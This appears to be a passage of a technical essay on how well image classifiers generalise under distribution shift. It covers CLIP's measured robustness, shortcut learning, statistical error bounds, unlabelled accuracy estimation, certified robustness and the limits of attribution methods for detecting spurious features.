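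Networks with similar designs could still share accidental errors, so the researchers also chose the images with one family of architectures and tested with another, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This weakened the correlations but did not remove the reversal.

They compared the chosen subsets with random subsets of the same size, and the random ones kept the strong positive correlation. On the images that networks most often mislabelled, correlations were mostly near zero, although they reached −0.44 for the X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5 at some subset sizes. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the strongest reversals. Picking the images least like the training images did not produce those reversals either. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict.

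These checks make it unlikely that the reversals are accidents of the search. But the researchers held out networks, not images, so we do not know how well the pattern would hold for new patients at the same hospital.

The size of a subset is also easy to misread, because a few images can make the correlation negative for the whole subset. Suppose that, out of 100 images, better networks do much better on 23, worse on 10, and the same on the other 67. If we remove the 23, the other 77 show a negative correlation, even though better networks do worse on only 10 of them. The X-ray result therefore does not mean that shortcuts harm the diagnosis of 77% of patients.

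Wrong test labels could also cause a reversal. In a task with two answers, a network that correctly diagnoses 90% of patients will match only 10% of the wrong labels, while one that correctly diagnoses 70% will match 30%. The better network then appears to do worse on the mislabelled images. The comparison with the most often mislabelled images does not fully rule this out, because weak networks would match many of the wrong labels by luck.

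There is some evidence that the selected X-rays have something medical in common. Of these images, 68% had a label for certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole set. The proportions of men and women and of racial groups also differed. These differences suggest where to look for a shortcut, but they do not identify it. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images in other datasets, but the descriptions were not reliable.

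### Choosing a model by its test score

A robustness test estimates accuracy under new conditions only if the test images played no part in developing the network. If engineers train 50 networks, test them all on images from a new hospital and release the best, they have used those images in development, even though they never trained on them.

Part of the winner's advantage may be luck. Suppose all 50 networks have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 1,000 images. Each network's score then varies by about 1.3 points through chance. If the networks' errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 83% on average. Real networks tend to make errors on the same images, so chance usually raises the top score by less. A larger test set reduces this effect further.

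The winner may also be truly better at that hospital because it happens to suit the hospital's stains or scanners. A larger test set does not remove this advantage, which may not carry over to other hospitals. The score is still a fair guide to how the network performs at the hospital used to choose it, but not at hospitals that had no part in its development.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new data sources is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing among the models it produces. Earlier studies had used different datasets, architectures and selection rules, which made their results hard to compare. The paper introduced DomainBed, a common testing framework with seven datasets, nine training methods and three selection rules. Under consistent conditions, careful ordinary training performed as well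 as the best methods designed to generalise to new sources.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the network that is most accurate on held-out images from the training sources. Teney and colleagues object that this rule discards any network that is more robust but less accurate on such images, so researchers who follow it can never discover whether such networks exist. Engineers with labelled images from enough places can avoid both problems. For example, they can train on images from some hospitals, choose a network using images from others, and keep images from at least one more for a final test that they run once.

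Pretraining can also expose a network to the test conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation requires the test source to be unseen but does not explicitly address pretrained weights. A team that tests on sketches may leave them out of its own training but start from a network pretrained on thousands of them.

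### The dispute over CLIP

Web-scale training makes this problem much worse. Researchers were impressed that CLIP, which was not trained specifically for ImageNet's categories, lost far less accuracy on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and similar tests than networks that were. But its training images came from the internet, which contains plenty of drawings and oddly placed objects, so CLIP may have trained on images like those in the tests.

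Fang and colleagues tested which part of CLIP's training made it more robust. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, then trained one network on the text and another on the category labels, using the same images. The networks trained with text fell roughly on the same line as ordinary ImageNet networks, so learning from language did not in itself make a network more robust. The number of images did not explain the difference either, because earlier experiments had shown that removing training images at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage almost entirely to its training images, which are more diverse than ImageNet's.

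Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, dispute how CLIP's advantage was measured. Effective robustness compares a model's score on shifted images with the score expected from its performance on an ordinary test. Earlier studies used ImageNet as the ordinary test even for models trained on other images. This put CLIP at a disadvantage on the ordinary test, which lowered its expected score on shifted images and made its actual score look more impressive.

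Shi and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a large collection of captioned Flickr images. The YFCC networks seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when the researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet networks mostly seemed more robust when they measured it on held-out YFCC images.

They solved this by predicting each network's shifted accuracy from its accuracy on both ordinary sources, fitting a plane instead of a line. They applied this method to CLIP-style networks trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The networks' average effective robustness on four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation the prediction accounted for rose from 0.216 with one source to 0.982 with two.

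CLIP may still be good at recognising drawings, but we could have predicted its accuracy on them from its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and web images, without supposing that it has a special ability to cope with change. For larger published networks trained on LAION, which the researchers had not used to fit the plane, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. ImageNet-R was one exception, with 7.49 points remaining. The method also requires knowledge of the training data, which many developers keep private.

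A simpler possibility is that CLIP's training data included the test images or similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-duplicates of the test images in a version of LAION with about 400 million images. In ImageNet-Sketch, 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% that had one in ImageNet's own training set. These can't account for much of CLIP's score, since they can contribute at most 3.1 percentage points. But many more of the sketches had a similar image in LAION, and CLIP was more accurate on those. It recognised about 35% of the sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

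Unusual sketches may be harder to recognise, so that comparison does not establish the cause. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP after removing the similar images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. This left the test images no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's success.

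This method removes the training images most similar to each test image but leaves many other drawings in place, so a network could still learn what drawings look like from sketches of other subjects. In a 2024 follow-up, several of the same researchers separated LAION's natural photographs from its drawings and other renditions, and trained CLIP on one style at a time. CLIP lost much of its advantage on the style left out of its training. The researchers concluded that training on web-scale data gives an illusion of generalising to new kinds of image.

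The two experiments are compatible. CLIP can classify a test image correctly without having trained on a near-copy, but it does seem to need training examples of the same general kind. The reason for CLIP's accuracy hardly matters to an engineer whose Q consists of photographs and drawings like those on the web, because CLIP is accurate on them either way. It matters a great deal for conditions that are rare online, such as images from a new hospital scanner, because CLIP's success with sketches would be weak evidence that it will be accurate there too.

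Salaudeen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When they tested models like CLIP on the subsets from OODSelect, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on either the ordinary or the shifted images. Both sets may have been absent from the training data or, since many of the datasets are public, both may have been included in it.

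### The watermark in ImageNet

In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues described a shortcut that established ImageNet tests had missed. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. The researchers added a similar transparent watermark to the ordinary test images in every category and called the result ImageNet-W. Nearly all the modern networks they tested, including large ones trained on web-scale data, were less accurate on these images. Networks also became more likely to label images "carton".

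Ordinary held-out images could not reveal that models rely on the watermark, because it appears mainly on pictures of cartons in those images too, so relying on it helps. ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R change the image quality, the selection of photographs, the pose or the style, but none systematically puts the watermark on pictures of other objects. Li and colleagues could build a test for this reliance only after they had noticed the watermark.

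## What statistical tests and formal certificates can guarantee

A guarantee about a network's errors that held regardless of which features the network used would cover even unnoticed shortcuts. Engineers can seek such a guarantee by counting failures in a large sample, estimating accuracy from unlabelled images, or proving that small changes to an image cannot change the label the network assigns. Each method works only under an assumption about how the conditions of use can differ from those of the test.

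### Counting failures

Suppose a network mislabels a share p of the images from some source, and engineers test it on n images drawn independently from that source. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes, so a perfect score is evidence that p is small. For a bound at 95% confidence, we find the p that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

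(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, its error rate is at most about 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no errors. A single error in n images raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.047% for 10,000 images.

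The rule requires no knowledge of how the network works, but the test images must be independent and come from the conditions in which the network will be used. Ten frames of the same cow, taken seconds apart, are closer to one test than to ten. If all 10,000 images came in bursts of ten like this, they would amount to about 1,000 independent tests, and the bound would rise to 0.3%.

The bound can also fail badly when a rare condition becomes common. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a cow on a beach, and the network gets all of those pictures wrong and all others right. Its error rate is 0.01%, which is within the bound, and a test of 10,000 pictures has a 37% chance of including no cows on beaches. If engineers use the network on a coast where 20% of the pictures show cows on beaches, its error rate will be 20%, more than 600 times the bound.

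Engineers can apply the same rule to a single condition by counting only the test images that show it. The table assumes 10,000 test images and no errors. Its last two rows use the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for such small numbers.

| Share of images showing the condition | Expected number in the test | Upper bound on error under that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
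| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 95% |

To bound the error on beach pictures at 0.03%, engineers would need 10,000 of them, or about 100 million pictures from the original source.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this human rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

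A fleet that drives this far will probably have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed for two harder goals. The last row of the table assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
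| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate a low death rate before the cars go on sale.

Companies have since driven much further, mostly by putting cars into service. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence about injuries on those routes, but much weaker evidence about snowy mountain roads, because the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

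Rare failures are still hard to measure in a single city. Waymo reports 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, enough to show statistically significant reductions in airbag deployments and injuries. Human drivers would have been involved in about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over that distance. If such crashes happen independently, an average human driver would have about a 30% chance of having none, so having none would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less prone to these crashes than human drivers.

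In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, one researcher objects that this kind of calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes into service, so they already have some confidence in it, and safe driving adds to that confidence. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

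The same reasoning applies to a cow classifier. Suppose engineers believe that it either never fails on beach pictures or fails on one in 1,000, and it then labels 1,000 beach pictures correctly. If they were 90% sure beforehand that it never fails, they should now be 96% sure, but if they were 50% sure, they should now be only 73% sure. Engineers who cannot tell whether the classifier relies on the cow's shape or on the grass lack one good reason to be confident before the test.

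### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled pictures from the place where they will use a network. The network gives a confidence with each answer, and this confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses this to estimate accuracy on the unlabelled images, with a method called average thresholded confidence.

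1. Choose a score for how sure the network is, such as its confidence in its top label.
2. Measure the network's error rate on labelled held-out images from the training source.
3. Find the threshold at which the share of those images with a lower score equals the error rate.
4. Run the network on unlabelled images from the new place. The share that score below the threshold is the estimated error rate there.

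Suppose a network mislabels 8% of its held-out images, and its confidence is below 0.70 on 8% of all held-out images. If its confidence is below 0.70 on 23% of the pictures from a new farm, its estimated accuracy there is 77%. The two held-out percentages must match, but the images below the threshold need not be the ones the network mislabels.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of shift, including those in ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and the WILDS datasets. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

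The method assumes that the threshold from the training source also suits the new images. That assumption can fail if the network relies on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that relies on the background might label every cow on a beach "camel" with a confidence of 0.95. All these pictures would score above the threshold of 0.70, so their estimated accuracy would be 100% when the true accuracy was zero.

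Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures under every kind of shift. Suppose a method knows the exact distribution of labelled images at the source and of unlabelled images at the new place. Even then, it can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if this knowledge, together with some assumption about the shift, leaves only one possible relationship between those images and their labels. Every method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state it.

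A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a crude classifier receives only the colour of a picture's background, and answers "cow" for green and "camel" for beige. In the training source, half of the animals are cows and half are camels. The background is green for 90% of the cows and 30% of the camels, so the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. At a new site, 84% of the backgrounds are green, and there are at least two possible explanations for the change.

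| What changed | What stayed the same | Error at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the animals are now cows | How often each species stands on green | 12% |
| More of the places are green | The mix of animals on each colour | 23% |

Label shift and covariate shift can both explain the same unlabelled data, so a method that uses only those data cannot give the right answer in both cases.

### Whether a cow is a cow in any picture

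One could object that real photographs show the animal as well as the background, so the right label for a given photograph never changes. On this view, the shift must be covariate shift, and Garg and colleagues agree that we can estimate accuracy under covariate shift. We weight each labelled source image by how common such images are at the new place relative to the source, and then calculate the weighted error.

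But their definition of covariate shift also requires that every kind of image at the new place occur in the source. Suppose beach pictures make up 0.01% of the source images and 50% of the new ones. Each labelled beach picture from the source then gets a weight of 5,000. A set of 10,000 labelled images would contain about one beach picture, so the estimate would depend largely on whether the network got that picture right. If the source never produces beach pictures, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and no labelled picture can represent the new ones.

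The objection is correct that the labelling rule stays the same. But the proof about unseen beaches shows that source data do not determine the labels for kinds of image they never contain. People can supply those labels, but the method was supposed to make that unnecessary. Engineers could use another network to label the beach pictures, but they would then need to know how accurate that network is on beaches.

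### How many labels the new place requires

Engineers who can label some images from the new place can measure accuracy there directly. If the accuracy is near 90%, 1,000 independently chosen images are enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. But average accuracy can be high even when accuracy is poor for some classes, and a guarantee for every class requires more labels.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels when they are unsure. The set should include the right label for, say, 90% of the images in every class. It should also be small, because returning every possible label would meet that target but be useless.

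If the shift can be of any kind, labelled source images and unlimited unlabelled images from the new place are provably not enough, in general, to produce reliable prediction sets that are no larger than necessary. Two places can be indistinguishable without labels but require different prediction sets, so a method that is reliable in both must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

With labels, the researchers set a threshold for each class that decides when to include it. If K is the number of classes and ε is the acceptable error in the thresholds, the number of labelled images grows in proportion to

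K × log K / ε²

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of labels, and going from ten classes to 1,000 multiplies it by 300.

Their procedure also has a minimum sample size, below which it must always include the class. For a 90% target at 95% confidence, the minimum is 42 labelled images per class with two classes and 101 per class with 1,000.

These results are about sets of labels, so they do not give the number of images needed to measure ordinary accuracy. Han and colleagues also note that guarantees without new labels remain possible if we know enough about the shift, for example that only the class proportions have changed.

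### Certificates from random noise

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's label for an image will stay the same if the image changes by less than a stated amount, called the radius. Researchers developed certificates to protect against adversaries who alter images too slightly for people to notice. They usually measure the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where each value ranges from 0 to 1.

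*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved randomised smoothing, a method that can certify a classifier of any design.

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ.
2. Label each copy with the original network, and return the most common label.
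3. From the counts, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.

If p is above one half, the most common label cannot change within the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function used in the accuracy-on-the-line plots. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58.

The formula works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible network would switch labels at a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction of the change. Even for that network, after a change of size d, the share of copies with the original label is at least

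Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.25 could lower the share from 99% to about 91%, and the share stays above one half until d reaches R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the network.

Certification is slow because it requires counting the labels a model gives to many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample cannot prove that p is exactly 1, so 100,000 copies limit the radius to about four times σ.

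### Why a certified network can still rely on grass

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Changing half of them by 0.2 moves the image by about 55, roughly 95 times the radius of 0.58. Replacing a pasture with sand could easily change a picture that much. Brightening every pixel by one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale moves the image by about 1.5, which is also outside the radius.

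A certified network may therefore rely entirely on the background. Random noise largely averages out over a big green field, so a classifier that uses the field's average colour would give nearly every noisy copy of a photo of a cow on grass the same label, and the photo would get a large certified radius. A photo of a cow on a beach that the classifier labels "camel" could also get a large radius, because a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable.

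Certificates give useful information about patterns that people cannot see. If no change within the certified radius can alter the model's label for an image, the label does not depend on any pattern that such a change could erase. A certificate with a large enough radius could therefore rule out complete dependence on a faint pattern in a cow's coat, at least for that image.

### Current certified accuracies

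Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Recent methods have improved it by removing the noise from each copy before labelling it, and by choosing a suitable noise level for each image. A method by Carlini and colleagues removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of network used to generate images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for that method and introduces one that also chooses the noise level, because low noise works better for small radii and high noise for large ones.

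*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other approach, which limits the network's sensitivity by design. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the image, L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" when its output is positive and "camel" when it is negative. An output of s then cannot change sign unless the image changes by at least |s|/L. Calculating this radius takes only one run of the network, and the guarantee has no chance of error from sampling.

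Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but this limit is often far too high to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore use weight matrices that preserve distances exactly, and keep the limit for the whole network at 1. They trained networks with up to two billion weights this way.

The table gives results on ImageNet. The studies used different networks, so small differences between them mean little.

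| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, noise removal | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, noise removal | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, variable noise | 0.5 | 74.0% | 60.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, variable noise | 1.0 | 74.0% | 48.0% |
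| Hu and colleagues, limited sensitivity | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, limited sensitivity | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy has improved a good deal since 2019, but it is still far below the 86% accuracy that BiT reached on ordinary ImageNet images without certificates. Sun and colleagues' method does worse than Carlini and colleagues' at both radii in the table. At a radius of 2.0, however, it still certifies 17.0% of images, while Carlini and colleagues' method certifies none with the noise level used here.

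Hu and colleagues added images made by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised one of their network designs' certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. The original training set was therefore too small to give the best resistance to small changes, but this gain is not evidence that the network would classify images with new backgrounds more accurately.

### Rotation and weather

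Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves the edges of everything in it, which can change the pixel values by far more than these radii. A certificate for rotation therefore has to treat the angle as the quantity that varies. Researchers work on certificates for such changes, which are often called semantic changes. Hu and colleagues cite one example, COMMIT, a 2025 method for systems that combine several sensors.

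A certificate needs a mathematical description of the change to the image and a limit on its size. Such a description is simple for rotation but not for weather. Engineers could write a formula for artificial fog and certify a network against it up to some thickness, but they would still need photographs of real fog to check that the formula was realistic.

Even a perfect certificate for rotation would not rule out the grass shortcut, because a rotated picture of a cow in a field still shows the grass. Certifying a classifier against changes of background would require a formula that covered every background in Q, including those nobody had thought to photograph.

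## Whether explanations of predictions reveal shortcuts

Engineers can certify a network only against changes they have thought to describe. An explanation of a prediction might reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. For example, in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists this among the popular examples of the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

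The copyright tag was easy to notice once researchers knew where to look, because it was visible, occupied one small area and was clearly not part of a horse. Grass behind a cow is a less obvious shortcut, since it surrounds the animal and people expect to see it there. A camera trace is even harder to notice because it is faint and can cover the whole picture.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution map scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output for "horse" and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the output among the units in proportion to their contribution to the next layer, until all of it has been assigned to pixels. A high score on a copyright tag in the image then suggests that the tag contributed to the answer.

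Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many heatmaps into clusters so that people do not have to examine them one by one. Delzer and Bender demonstrate it on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape. A person still has to work out what each cluster means.

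A concept test measures whether a named property, such as a striped pattern, affects the score for a class. Researchers collect images with and without the property, then train a linear classifier to separate them using the network's internal values at one layer. The classifier's weights give a direction v that represents the concept. For a given image,

sensitivity to the concept = (gradient of the class score) · v

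The result is positive if moving the internal values slightly in that direction raises the score. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The examiner has to choose the concept to test.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their effect on the network's loss for a particular test image. Influence functions estimate how that loss would change if a training image counted slightly more during training. If the top-ranked images for a photograph of a horse all had copyright tags, an examiner might suspect that the network was relying on the tag.

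### Networks with a planted shortcut

Explanations had revealed several shortcuts by 2022, but people often struggled to use them to find a model's faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether the successful examiners had succeeded because they already knew or suspected what they were looking for.

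The study used X-rays of hands, which the network had to sort by age group, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three artefacts in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and measured how often the network then switched to that class. A network counted as a shortcut network if it switched more than 85% of the time. For clean networks, the rate had to be below 10% for every artefact and class.

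Adebayo and colleagues made three main comparisons between attribution maps, scoring each pair with a standard measure of visual similarity. Two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- Detection of a known artefact: the shortcut network's map for an image with the artefact, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high score is good.
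- Cause for concern: the two networks' maps for an image without the artefact. A high score means that an examiner who has only such images would get no warning.
- False alarms: the two networks' maps for an image with the artefact. A high score means that a clean network could look as if it used the artefact.

They also compared the clean network's map with the ideal map. The table gives the hand X-ray results for four attribution methods. The gradient method scores each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the output, and the other three are variations on this method.

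| Method | Tag, shortcut network and ideal map | Tag, clean network and ideal map | Blur, shortcut network and ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag reasonably well but mostly missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was in the images. The clean networks' maps also highlighted the tag, although adding the tag rarely changed those networks' answers. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean networks matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that used the tag (0.71). An examiner who treated every highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would therefore reject some clean networks.

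Guided backpropagation has the best detection score for the tag, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type produce maps that hardly depend on the weights in a network's later layers. Such a map can highlight a tag because the tag is conspicuous, even if the network does not use it.

When the hand X-rays contained no tag, the similarity between the maps of shortcut and clean networks was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an examiner to an unknown tag. By their own scale, the maps with the lower scores differed considerably. But if two clean networks were trained with different seeds, their maps would probably differ too, and an examiner with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

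When the researchers tested for each shortcut by name, concept tests could detect the tag and the stripes but were poor at detecting the blur. These tests gave fewer false alarms than attribution maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no statistically significant difference between shortcut and clean networks. They also tried ACE, which looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

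The rankings of training images could reveal an artefact if the examiner chose a test image that contained it, because the top-ranked images then tended to contain it too. But rankings are commonly judged by the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class. This share rose for networks that used shortcuts, so an examiner who relied on it could gain confidence in a faulty network.

### People using the explanations

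The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of the participants received a warning about possible artefacts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation provided | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
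|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, people who saw explanations doubted it slightly more than people who saw only its predictions, but their median of 3 was not a rejection. The rankings lowered confidence in the clean network by the same amount, so they did not help people tell the two networks apart.

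These results support using explanations for the limited purpose of checking whether a model relies on a visible artefact that an engineer already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking an image that contains the artefact and making an attribution map for the class it is linked to. An engineer who does not suspect the artefact has no reason to choose that image or class.

### Information that people cannot see

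A person examining an explanation of a prediction might miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it or because people cannot recognise the sign. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) separates these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier.

The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones. They trained the detector to tell the two groups apart using explanations of 70 networks from each group, then tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 networks, made from images it had not seen. The score is the detector's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

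| Images | Artefact | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is above chance, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. This was true even for images that had no artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On such images from 3dshapes, the detector was right at least 98% of the time using attribution maps, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in the maps.

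Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. In their experiment, attribution maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known artefact, where an ideal explanation would score 1. The detector's accuracy on the noise was 51%, which correctly indicates that the noise contained no useful information. This criticism may not apply fully to the original results, because Adebayo and colleagues calculated a similarity close to zero between two images of random noise.

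The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that people cannot use. But the detector had a large advantage over an engineer with a single cow classifier. It had learned from 140 networks, each labelled as shortcut or clean, and the shortcut networks in its training and test sets all relied on the same artefact. The artefact was unknown only in that nobody described it to the detector. A high score therefore does not show that a detector trained on networks that rely on squares would recognise one that relies on grass.

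### Auditing and correction when the shortcut is known

Newer methods can describe a shortcut in more detail, and sometimes reduce a network's reliance on it, but they generally need people to supply information about the shortcut first.

A network may use a shortcut differently in different images, and an average heatmap can hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the maps of three networks for each image. The first is the network being audited. The second is trained for the same task, but on data in which the suspected shortcut is roughly balanced across the labels. The third predicts the shortcut itself, such as whether the background is land or water. Areas where the first network's map resembles the third's in ways that the second's does not account for may be linked to the shortcut. The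 method then groups images with similar patterns.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets, with two architectures. In one dataset, networks had to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, but 90% of the blond people in the training set were women. The method found a group of images that the network often got wrong. Of the ten images that fitted the group best, nine were misclassified, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Across the datasets, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained substantially more than 20% of the errors.

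They also used the maps to weaken internal values linked to the shortcut and strengthen those linked to the task. For a vision transformer on Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background was 41.6 percentage points, and five rounds of adjustment reduced it by 17.7 points. On Camelyon17, where the staining affects the whole slide, adjustment reduced a gap of 31.6 points by only 6.6.

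The groups are different patterns linked to one suspected shortcut and do not cover every shortcut the network uses. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would have to find candidate shortcuts some other way and test them one at a time.

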